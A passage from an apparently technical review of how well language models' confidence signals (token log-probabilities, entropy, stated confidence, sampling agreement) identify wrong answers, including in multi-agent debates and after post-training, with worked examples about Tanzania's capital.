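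A bet on winning also differs from a belief in a fact, because the experimenters assigned the sides and a model can rate its case likely to win even if it would reject that case when asked directly. The experiment also had no control in which a model wrote three speeches without an opponent, so the rise in bets could come mostly from the model's own accumulating arguments rather than the exchange.

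### Confidence in answers that can be checked

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tracked the confidence that models stated in debates about medicine, finance, programming and other subjects, using questions with right or wrong answers. Between the first and last rounds, average confidence rose by 5.5 points to 93.1% in debates that ended with a right answer, and by 10.5 points to 89.3% in those that ended with a wrong one. Subtracting the rises gives starting values of about 87.6% and 78.8%, so the gap shrank from almost nine points to less than four.

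This is closer to the problem of a confidently wrong answer than the bets are, but its design has a similar gap because the agents never answered again without seeing their peers' responses. Debates that ended wrong also started with lower confidence, so it had more room to rise.

Models that only read a debate can instead become less confident. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judge models' confidence fell by 3.3 to 4.7 points after they read a debate, in all seven setups with several judges. It rose again by 0.5 to 1.6 points after the judges discussed the question among themselves. In panels without diverse judges, confidence after this discussion had an AUROC of 0.44 and 0.48 for telling right answers from wrong ones, no better than guessing. Taking part in an argument may raise confidence more than reading one does, though these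 judges and Pitre and colleagues' debaters were different models doing different tasks.

Consensus rises much more steeply than stated confidence. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate among three copies of a model with reflection, in which each copy revises its answer alone, on questions where the copies had first disagreed. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting groups. Three debating copies were by then equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent ones, by the formula for correlated voters used earlier. After only three rounds, debate had already produced more unanimous wrong answers than reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model.

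### Changing the tone without changing the answer

Stated agreement in a debate depends heavily on the instructions. Qian had groups of two or three models debate 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. At each turn the prompt asked for a friendly, neutral or hostile reply. Qian then measured five things:

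- how far the model said it agreed with its peer;
- how much agreement a judge model found in the text of the reply;
- whether the model changed its chosen option at that turn;
- how the token probability of its option and its support for its earlier written position changed;
- whether its last option and position matched its first.

Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, but in only 10% to 19% under hostile ones. The judge model's ratings matched these labels in 82% to 92% of cases, so the replies did read differently. But models changed their option in only 4% to 5% of turns and nearly always ended with the one they had started with. When Qian secretly instructed some models to oppose their peer's central conclusion, the peers changed their option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

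Qian could read token probabilities for two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Before a turn, Qian asked the model in a separate request to pick an option by writing a single letter, without reasoning first. After a peer disputed a model's answer, the probability of that answer rose by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen and fell by 1.3 points for Inkling. Across all later turns, the probability of the option the model already held averaged more than 90% for both. By this measure, the models were about as confident in an answer that a peer had just disputed as in any other.

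Another measure showed that the arguments had some effect. Qian showed each model either its peer's argument or meaningless filler of similar length, then asked it to rate its own earlier written position from 1 to 7. In exchanges where both sides reported disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's averages were nearly the same, at 6.97 and 6.84. The argument weakened Qwen's support for its reasons, but the probability of its option was too close to 100% to reveal this.

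### The effect of an answer already in the context

When Qwen had seen only the question, it gave a probability of 45.9% to the option it would later hold. At the next reading, when the context also contained its own answer and a peer's message, the probability was 93.0%. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes these increases to the model having stated an answer, but the comparison doesn't separate that effect from any effect of the peer's message.

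Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, isolated the effect of showing a model its own earlier answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They computed its confidence from the scores behind its token probabilities, rescaled to fit its accuracy. They then asked for a final answer in a second prompt, which either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". In the simplest version, this prompt contained no other new information. Average confidence in the first choice stayed within 0.001 of where it should have been when the answer was hidden, but was 0.21 too high when it was shown.

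In a test with a very easy question, which of two numbers is even, the experimenters showed the model a wrong answer as if it were its own. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the answer shown was its real one, so it was not just copying what it saw. A visible answer has less influence when the model can easily see that it is wrong. On a question the model finds hard, it is less able to spot the error and counteract the added confidence.

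Batra and colleagues found a related effect in debates. They measured the log-probabilities of two competing options, the agent's own and a peer's. They then swapped the labels on the two messages, so that the peer's text appeared as the agent's own. The swap shifted the difference in log-probability by 0.75 to 1.30, depending on the model, in favour of the option now labelled as the agent's own. If the two options had been equally likely before the swap, the favoured one would now have 68% to 79% of their combined probability. Moving the same text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect.

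Once an answer is in the context, its token probability partly measures consistency with earlier text. In the Tanzania debate, Model A's probability for "Dar" rose from 0.55 to 0.90 between the opening and final answers. Some or all of that rise could have occurred because Model A had already written "Dar es Salaam", even if Model B had contributed nothing. Someone who sees only the final 0.90 can't tell how much of it came from this effect.

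Kumaran and colleagues' results also suggest why Model B might give in. When they told Gemma that an adviser model disagreed and how accurate the adviser was, Gemma's confidence changed too much. For example, if a model has 0.80 confidence in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the only alternative, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of (0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence changed by 2.58 times the correct amount on average. A change that large would lower the confidence in this example to 0.37, and the model would switch. Showing Gemma its first answer offset much of this effect, reducing how often it switched when the adviser disagreed from 85.0% to 39.2%.

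### Why do models switch on exam questions?

Qian's models rarely changed their options, but models in other debates switch often. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o answered questions from MMLU-Pro. Most of their switching did not require debate, since the copies changed 37.0% of their answers when merely asked to reconsider, compared with 46.9% after seeing their peers' answers and 50.6% after also seeing their peers' reasoning.

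The choice of questions explains part of the contrast. Hao and colleagues measured switching only on the 1,040 of 4,900 questions where the five copies initially disagreed, and only 36.9% of the initial answers to those questions were right. A model is most likely to be unsure on such questions. Qian's opinion questions were not filtered for disagreement, and because they have no right answer, a peer can't point to a mistake in a calculation.

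How often a model changes its answer also depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. When asked to reconsider MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. On another exam, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Papers also count switches differently. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that at least one agent changed position in 66.7% of debates on questions that require combining several facts. That figure counts debates, so it will be higher than the share of individual answers that changed.

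Batra and colleagues' measurements suggest that it is possible to distinguish stable from unstable answers early. They interrupted agents that had just read their peers' messages, before the agents wrote any reasoning, and made them choose an option immediately. Among agents that kept their answer, the forced choice matched it 97% to 99% of the time. Among those that switched, the forced choice already matched the new answer in 65.4% of cases for Qwen3.5-9B, 52.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 48.5% for Gemma-4-E4B. When agents revised alone, the corresponding figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%.

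Thus about half or more of the switches in these debates were detectable before the agent had given any reason for them. The reasoning that followed may have mainly defended a choice the agent had already made. If so, confident wording or high token probabilities in that reasoning are poor evidence that the agent weighed both answers. All three models are small, and larger ones may settle on their answers later.

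### Reading confidence before or after the debate

Confidence measured before the debate isn't influenced by peers or by the model's own earlier answer. But it can't reflect a mistake that a peer later points out, and if the model switches, it no longer applies to the model's current answer. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's token-based confidence before the exchange differed only modestly between right and wrong answers. Using nine measurements from the opening round, they could predict fairly well which copies would adopt a peer's answer (AUROC 0.80), but they were less able to predict which would give up a right answer for a wrong one (AUROC 0.66).

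Uncertainty measured later in a debate can still help identify wrong answers. *The Value of Variance* (2026) reports that measures of uncertainty fall as a debate gets longer, but on school word problems, wrong answers still had more uncertainty than right ones, even when one agent was malicious. The timing of the measurement also matters within a single response, since Keramati and colleagues found that token probability started high and dropped sharply within the first 50 tokens.

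Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, directly compared confidence before and after one round of debate between pairs of open models. They discarded the least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers across the steps. This average, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, is higher when wrong answers tend to have low confidence. The table gives its change after debate, in points, alongside the change in F1, which measures the quality of the answers.

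| Task | F1 | Area, using token probability | Area, using stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | −4.8 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| Judging a writer's stance (VAST) | −6.0 | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Judging a writer's stance (EZStance) | −8.2 | −5.3 | −5.1 |
| Detecting hate speech (HatEval) | −3.3 | +0.9 | −8.4 |
| College exam questions (MMLU) | +4.4 | +7.6 | +8.4 |

Elahi and colleagues treat the area as a measure of how well confidence ranks answers, but it also falls when more of the answers are wrong. If confidence were random, the area would equal the accuracy. Most of the falls in the table accompany a larger fall in F1, so they don't show that confidence became worse at ranking answers. The clearest exception is stated confidence on hate speech, where the area fell much further than F1.

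They got a better result by using both the opening and later confidence readings. Each agent kept its new answer only if its confidence had risen by more than a set amount, which they tuned on questions with known answers. They then combined the two agents' confidence. Compared with the better single model before debate, the area rose on all five tasks, by 1.4 to 11.0 points, while F1 changed by between −0.9 and +3.4. Combining only the opening readings worked less well, so the later readings did help.

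Elahi and colleagues also had to correct the combined confidence for agreement between agents. If two agents each give the same answer with 0.80 confidence and their evidence is independent, the combined confidence should be (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94. To account for overlapping evidence, they fitted a discount to the combined log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The median discount kept 65% of the combined log-odds, which lowers 0.94 to 0.86. Some of the overlap would exist without any debate, because models often make the same errors.

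## What can log-probabilities tell us about whether an answer is right?

An error detector usually needs one score for a whole answer rather than a log-probability for each token. Different ways of computing that score can rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

### From token probabilities to one score

Suppose Model A opens the Tanzania debate with "The capital is Dar es Salaam", and each word is one token. The model gives "Dar" a probability of 0.55 and the other five words 0.99 each. Let *p*ₜ be the probability of token *t* given everything before it, and let *T* be the number of tokens. The last column of the table shows what happens if the model continues with "which is a large port city on the Indian Ocean coast of East Africa", which adds fourteen words at 0.99 each.

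| Score | Formula | 6 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | Σ ln *p*ₜ | −0.648 | −0.789 |
| Sequence probability | *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Mean log-probability | (1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ | −0.108 | −0.039 |
| Geometric mean | exp of the mean log-probability | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Minimum | smallest *p*ₜ | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The sequence probability is the chance that the model, sampling word by word, writes exactly this sentence. It is a product of probabilities below 1, so it falls with every added word. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives the log of the geometric mean, is meant to correct for this. But five easy words raise the geometric mean to 0.90, which hides the low probability of the one word that states the fact. The longer sentence makes the same uncertain claim but has a higher geometric mean and a lower sequence probability.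 Perplexity, another common score, is 1 divided by the geometric mean, so it has the same problem.

The minimum falls on the doubtful word in both sentences. However, it can be low either because the model doubts a fact or because it could phrase the answer in several ways. If the model had been equally likely to begin with "The" or "It", the minimum would be at most 0.50 even for an answer the model was sure of.

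Once the model has written "Dar", the words "es" and "Salaam" follow almost automatically. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to argue that the choice between candidate names happens mostly at the first token of the answer. A detector that could find that token would not need to average log-probabilities, but in a long argument it isn't obvious which token that is, and many researchers use the average. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show debaters the negative mean log-probability of each peer's answer as a measure of that peer's uncertainty. Keramati and colleagues instead keep the whole sequence of log-probabilities and compare different stretches of it.

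### Counting the alternatives

Unlike all of these scores, token entropy accounts for how the model divided the remaining probability. At each position it is −Σ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*), summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary. If "Dar" has probability 0.55, the first token of "Dodoma" has 0.40, and a third token has 0.05, the entropy is 0.85. If the model instead spreads the remaining 0.45 evenly over nine tokens, the entropy is 1.68, although the log-probability of "Dar" is the same. Researchers usually average the entropy over all positions, so here too a doubtful word may have little effect on the score when the other words are easy.

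A multiple-choice question avoids most of the trouble with wording because the answer is a single letter. If the options are A for Dar es Salaam, B for Dodoma, C for Arusha and D for Mwanza, the model might give these letters probabilities of 0.42, 0.36, 0.01 and 0.01, with the other 0.20 going to tokens such as "The". Dividing each letter's probability by their total of 0.80 gives 52.5% for Dar es Salaam and 45% for Dodoma.

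Kadavath and colleagues (2022) turned open questions into this form with a measure called P(True). As *BaseCal* (2026) describes it, the model reads its own answer and judges whether it is correct, and the probability of that judgement serves as the confidence. The measure is only as reliable as the judgement. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that when a language model acts as a judge, its next-token probabilities are badly overconfident and depend on the order of the options.

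### Semantic entropy

When a model answers freely, the probability of one answer can be split among several wordings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 2025). Semantic entropy is calculated with such wordings grouped as one answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect false answers in a 2024 *Nature* article.

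Calculating semantic entropy starts with asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. A second model checks each pair of answers and groups them together if each implies the other. A group's probability, *p*(*c*), is the sum of the sequence probabilities of its distinct answers. The semantic entropy is −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*) over the groups.

Counting answers is a simpler way to estimate the group probabilities. If six of ten answers name Dar es Salaam and four name Dodoma, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67. If all ten name Dar es Salaam, the entropy is 0 however they are worded, even though the answer is false. If those ten answers came in five wordings, two of each, an entropy calculated over wordings would be ln 5 = 1.61, making them look very uncertain.

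### What else affects the probability?

A token probability measures how predictable a particular wording was. Doubt about the fact lowers it, but so does a good synonym. Cao, Gambardella and colleagues tested a partial remedy in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026). At each position, they added up the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings, such as "TV" and "television", and of tokens that match the start of the text the model went on to write. Compared with plain sequence probability, this raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers by 0.03 to 0.06 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and by 0.01 to 0.02 on trivia. Synonyms therefore account for some of the missed errors, but probably not most.

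A question can also have several right answers. If a model divides its probability evenly among *N* equally good answers, each gets 1/*N*, so a correct reply looks doubtful. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests this with 539 factual questions, each rewritten in three ways. One version has a single answer, another accepts any of several, and the third leaves out information needed to answer. The paper uses the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking of answers and 1 for a perfect one.

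For Llama-3.3-70B, the ratio for sequence probability fell from 0.71 on questions with one answer to 0.21 on those with several, although accuracy fell only from 88.5% to 84.6%. The ratio for semantic entropy fell similarly, from 0.74 to 0.24, because grouping by meaning doesn't combine answers that are different but equally correct. The ratios fell less for smaller models, possibly because these models had often learned only one of the answers and kept repeating it.

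When a question was missing information, the models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and answered with lower measured uncertainty than they had for ordinary wrong answers. In a debate, two models could therefore both look confident while answering different versions of the same question.

### The effect of length

The two sentences about Dar es Salaam suggest that the sum and the mean have opposite length biases, and Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found this in practice. They fitted straight lines relating uncertainty to length. On German-to-English translations by Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with length (slope 0.445 on a normalized scale), while perplexity and mean token entropy fell (slopes −0.076 and −0.113). Translation quality hardly changed with length, so these trends mostly reflected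 length itself.

Their correction subtracts the uncertainty that the fitted line predicts for an answer of that length. On school word problems, longer answers are wrong more often, so for these they add back the part of the trend that matches the change in accuracy. This raised the prediction-rejection ratio by 0.09 for perplexity and 0.08 for mean token entropy, but did not change it for sequence probability. Sequence probability already penalizes long answers, and the penalty may be about right for this task. The best score therefore depends on whether longer answers to the questions being asked tend to be worse.

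Length can also distort the test of a detector. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, point out that researchers often use a program to decide which answers are right, and that the program makes mistakes. If these are unrelated to the detector's scores, they only pull its AUROC towards 0.5. For example, suppose that 10% of the answers marked right are wrong and 10% of those marked wrong are right. By their formula, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then appear to have

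0.80 × 0.81 + 0.20 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.18 = 0.74.

The three terms cover pairs with both marks correct, both wrong, and only one correct. All detectors lose accuracy in this calculation, but their ranking stays the same.

The ranking of detectors can change if marking mistakes depend on answer length. A program that compares the words of an answer with those of a short reference answer may mark a long, correct answer as wrong. Long answers also tend to have low sequence probability, so sequence probability appears to detect an error that doesn't exist. Santilli and colleagues compared eight detectors using seven ways of marking answers. Under methods based on word overlap or text similarity, counting tokens or characters was competitive with real detectors. When a language model compared the answers with the references, the same counts ranked last. The language model's marks also agreed better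 with those of people who checked 450 answers.

Differences in answer length can also inflate results for detectors that use attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, instead of log-probabilities. In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) found that controlling for length lowered these detectors' AUROC by up to 0.28. High published figures deserve some suspicion if the right and wrong answers differ in length and the test doesn't correct for it.

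### How well do the scores find errors?

Cao and colleagues tested sequence probability on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of factual questions. AUROC was 0.86 to 0.89 on TriviaQA, 0.73 to 0.79 on Natural Questions, and 0.70 to 0.75 on WebQuestions. It varied more between question sets than between models, so an AUROC measured on trivia is weak evidence of how well sequence probability will work on other questions.

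*Why Don't You Know?* compares several scores on the same answers. These are the AUROCs on the questions with one right answer, as marked by GPT-5:

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Perplexity | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

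With an AUROC of about 0.80, log-probabilities can help decide which answers to check first, but they aren't reliable enough to accept an answer unchecked. Semantic entropy has little or no advantage over sequence probability here, even though it requires several answers and a second model to compare them. It should help most when wording varies a lot, and these were short factual answers.

For GPT-4.1, a stronger model, however, stated confidence had a higher prediction-rejection ratio (0.86) than sequence probability (0.50) or semantic entropy (0.45). Stronger models may be better at reporting their uncertainty, but this comparison rests on only 28 errors, because GPT-4.1 answered 511 of the 539 questions correctly. On questions with several right answers, its ratio for stated confidence fell to 0.30.

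### What does post-training change?

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, which produces a base model. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which usually includes training it to imitate example answers and training it further on human preferences or on rewards for correct answers.

There is good reason to expect base models to be calibrated, because their training penalizes them by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability they gave the text that came next. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a 70% probability in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty is −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the average penalty to 0.673, the lowest possible value. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should make such easy improvements,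 provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

In more than 650 experiments, researchers tested whether language models' confidence matched their accuracy. They asked each question 50 times and measured confidence as the share of answers with the most common meaning. Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even models with under a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the model post-trained only to imitate example answers was still fairly well calibrated. Calibration became much worse after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

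Huang and colleagues explain how that method can produce overconfidence. Its penalty always falls as the gap between the two answers' probabilities widens, so training can keep widening the gap indefinitely, even if the model has no information about which answer is true. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes a related problem with training a model only on rewards for correct answers, which encourages it to guess when uncertain.

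Huang and colleagues measured the effect by giving 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their post-trained versions. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

| Model | Confident errors: base | Post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong: base | Post-trained | Expected calibration error: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
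| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Huang and colleagues emphasize that the number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35 after post-training, but the post-trained models also gave many more confident answers that were right. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose by a factor of roughly 3 to 10, and this share is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a confident answer. The loss of reliability is still serious, since a user who accepted every answer that the post-trained Qwen3-8B gave with confidence above 0.95 would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

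Huang and colleagues also tested how much of the increase remains without the chat format, the markers and instructions that surround a user's question. When they removed it from three post-trained models, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models, but only 51% of the original increase remained for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama-3-8B. These results don't support their conclusion that most of the increase comes from changes to the model itself. The chat format may contribute by encouraging fuller sentences, whose predictable words raise the geometric mean. The model itself still clearly changes, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) likewise finds that post-trained models are worse calibrated than base models with or without the chat format.

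Poorly calibrated scores can still be useful for ranking. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in the AUROC table were all post-trained, and sequence probability still put 77% to 80% of pairs in the right order. Huang and colleagues report a much worse result for semantic entropy on post-trained models, with an AUROC of 0.51 compared with 0.78 on base models. They report this alongside a test of answers that were already confident and wrong, so it may describe an unusually hard set of questions.

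Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models lost their calibration on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning, and became underconfident. Their most common answer to a word problem was almost always right, but many individual attempts gave a different answer. A model that has to work out an answer can't predict beforehand how often it will reach it, so the argument for expecting calibration no longer applies. Debaters usually write out their reasoning too, so calibration results from short answers are a poor guide to debates.

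### When token probabilities are unavailable

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can read all of its token probabilities. For models available only through a company's service, the company decides whether users can see them. *Why Don't You Know?* includes token-based scores for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but not for the later GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which do not expose token probabilities. A detector that works with one model may therefore not work with the provider's next one.

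Repeated sampling is the most direct substitute for log-probabilities. The counting version of semantic entropy needs only the text of the answers. A simpler score, the number of different meanings among the samples, had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78 for the three models in the table above, only 0.02 to 0.05 below sequence probability. Repeated sampling takes more compute, particularly in a debate, where repeating a late turn means generating a long response several times from the same transcript.

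Getting a model's stated confidence takes just one extra request. The bias towards a model's own earlier answer also affects this measure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports higher confidence when the answer appears as the model's own than when it comes from a user. Training can also improve stated confidence directly. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes a method that rewards a model both for being right and for reporting its confidence accurately. This requires a scoring rule that gives a model its best average score when it reports its confidence honestly. One such rule penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A model with a 60% chance of being right would have an average penalty of 0.24 if it reported 60%, but 0.40 if it reported 100%.

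The remaining option is to run the text through an open-weight model and read that model's probabilities, as in the cross-model check described earlier. This takes one pass and doesn't require generating new answers, but it measures how predictable the text is to the open-weight model, not how confident the original model was. A small model might assign "Dodoma" a low probability because it hasn't learned that Dodoma is Tanzania's capital, even if the original model gave it a high one.

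## Which confident errors do log-probabilities miss?

An uncertainty score can detect an error only if the model was uncertain when it answered. If Model A gives a probability of 0.99 to "Dar" in one debate and to "Dodoma" in another, both answers get the same score, and no formula or threshold can separate them. But confidence measures often disagree, so which errors are missed depends partly on the score used.

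Suppose a model gives "Dar" a probability of 0.80 and "Dodoma" 0.20. Researchers often draw repeated samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The probability of "Dar" rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94, and the chance that 15 samples all name Dar es Salaam is about 0.40. When that happens, the semantic entropy of the samples is zero, but the model's original log-probability for "Dar", −0.223, still indicates some uncertainty. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes more generally that token probability can in principle catch errors that a model repeats in every sample.

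### Errors that repeat in every sample

Token probability detects few confident errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error, and they called any other wrong answer an inconsistent error. They tested each detector on two sets of equal size, one for each type of error, with correct answers mixed in.

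The first two columns of figures are AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last column gives the range for self-consistent errors across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Self-consistent errors, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.63 |
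| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.81–0.93 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition of self-consistent errors. If these errors all have zero entropy, each can at best tie with a right answer, and AUROC counts a tie as half. An AUROC of 0.46 would result if 92% of the right answers also had zero entropy. The fall in token probability is more informative because Tan and colleagues didn't use token probabilities to select the errors.

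They also counted both types of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which are the hardest for these detectors to catch, therefore make up a larger share of a large model's errors. The models date from 2024, so the trend may not extend to current ones.

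Huang and colleagues found similar persistence in post-trained models. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with a token probability of at least 0.95 and drew ten more answers to each. 68.4% of the errors came back unchanged. They also tried five remedies that require no retraining, including repeated sampling and asking the model to correct itself. These removed at most about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers.

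The probe in the table is a small neural network trained on answers already marked right or wrong to recognize errors from the model's internal states. To add a second model, Tan and colleagues ran the first model's answer through it, trained another probe on its internal states, and took a weighted average of the two scores. They had noticed that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors.

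The size of the second model seems to matter more than its family. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to 0.836 with another Qwen and 0.845 with a Llama. Adding a model of 70 to 72 billion parameters raised it to 0.869 with a Qwen and 0.879 with a Llama. For the large Qwen, the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's probe and used only the larger model.

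### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested how this affects their errors by running Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B both with and without such a chain. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so differences in size or training can't explain the results. The full study also includes four other models and has 74,944 samples, eight per question for each model and mode, from three sets of mathematics problems and two multiple-choice exams.

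Althoubi's collision index is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn at random, are the same. If *n* samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give answer *a*, the index is

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

Suppose a model answers the Tanzania question eight times and names Dodoma three times. If four of the five wrong answers are Dar es Salaam and one is Arusha, the index is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/(5 × 4) = 0.6, and Dar es Salaam wins the vote. If two are Dar es Salaam, two are Arusha and one is Mwanza, the index is (2 + 2 + 0)/20 = 0.2, and Dodoma wins. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the vote gives the right answer only when the errors are scattered.

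Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. For the 8B model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on 500 mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on graduate-level science questions. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the problems they still got wrong may have been unusually hard. To control for this, Althoubi kept only problems with at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, but their consistent direction is good evidence of an effect.

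Greater accuracy roughly offset the harm to voting. On average, the share of problems that most samples got wrong fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it. Agreement between samples also remained a useful signal. For the 8B model, agreement had an AUROC of 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without on the four question sets not used for fitting. So a reasoning model makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones are more likely to win a vote.

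Althoubi tested a natural remedy, giving confident answers more weight in the vote, with six confidence signals separately and all six combined, on eight models (counting each Qwen mode as a model) and five sets of questions. None of the 280 comparisons with a plain majority vote showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, five differences were significant, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

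These tests had little power to detect a small benefit because the weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases. The weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the rest. Even if it had been right in all of them, weighting could have raised average accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. The study didn't test methods that discard low-confidence answers before the vote.

### When a higher log-probability points to an error

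In the combined score, a positive weight on a signal means higher values suggest a right answer. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. With reasoning, a more confident answer was therefore more likely to be wrong if the other five signals were the same.

The combination already includes agreement between samples, the strongest signal, so the negative weight doesn't mean that log-probability alone would rank answers backwards. The weights also come from a single fit without error margins. The fit used mathematics problems, where Qwen3-8B got only about 4% of answers wrong with reasoning on. The larger Qwen model's weight was negative in both modes, so Althoubi claims a reversal only for the smaller one.

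Log-probability may stop being useful when reasoning is turned on because, as in a debate, the answer is already in the context when the model states it. Althoubi cites Bahuguna (2026), in which samples that disagreed with the majority stated their answers as firmly as the rest.

Token entropy gives more direct evidence that a signal can change direction. For Olmo-3-Think-32B, a reasoning model, the entropy of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.80 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.39 on another. On the second set, treating low entropy as a sign of a right answer was worse than guessing. Anyone who uses such a signal therefore needs to check its direction for each model, mode and type of question, using examples with known answers.

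### Widespread misconceptions

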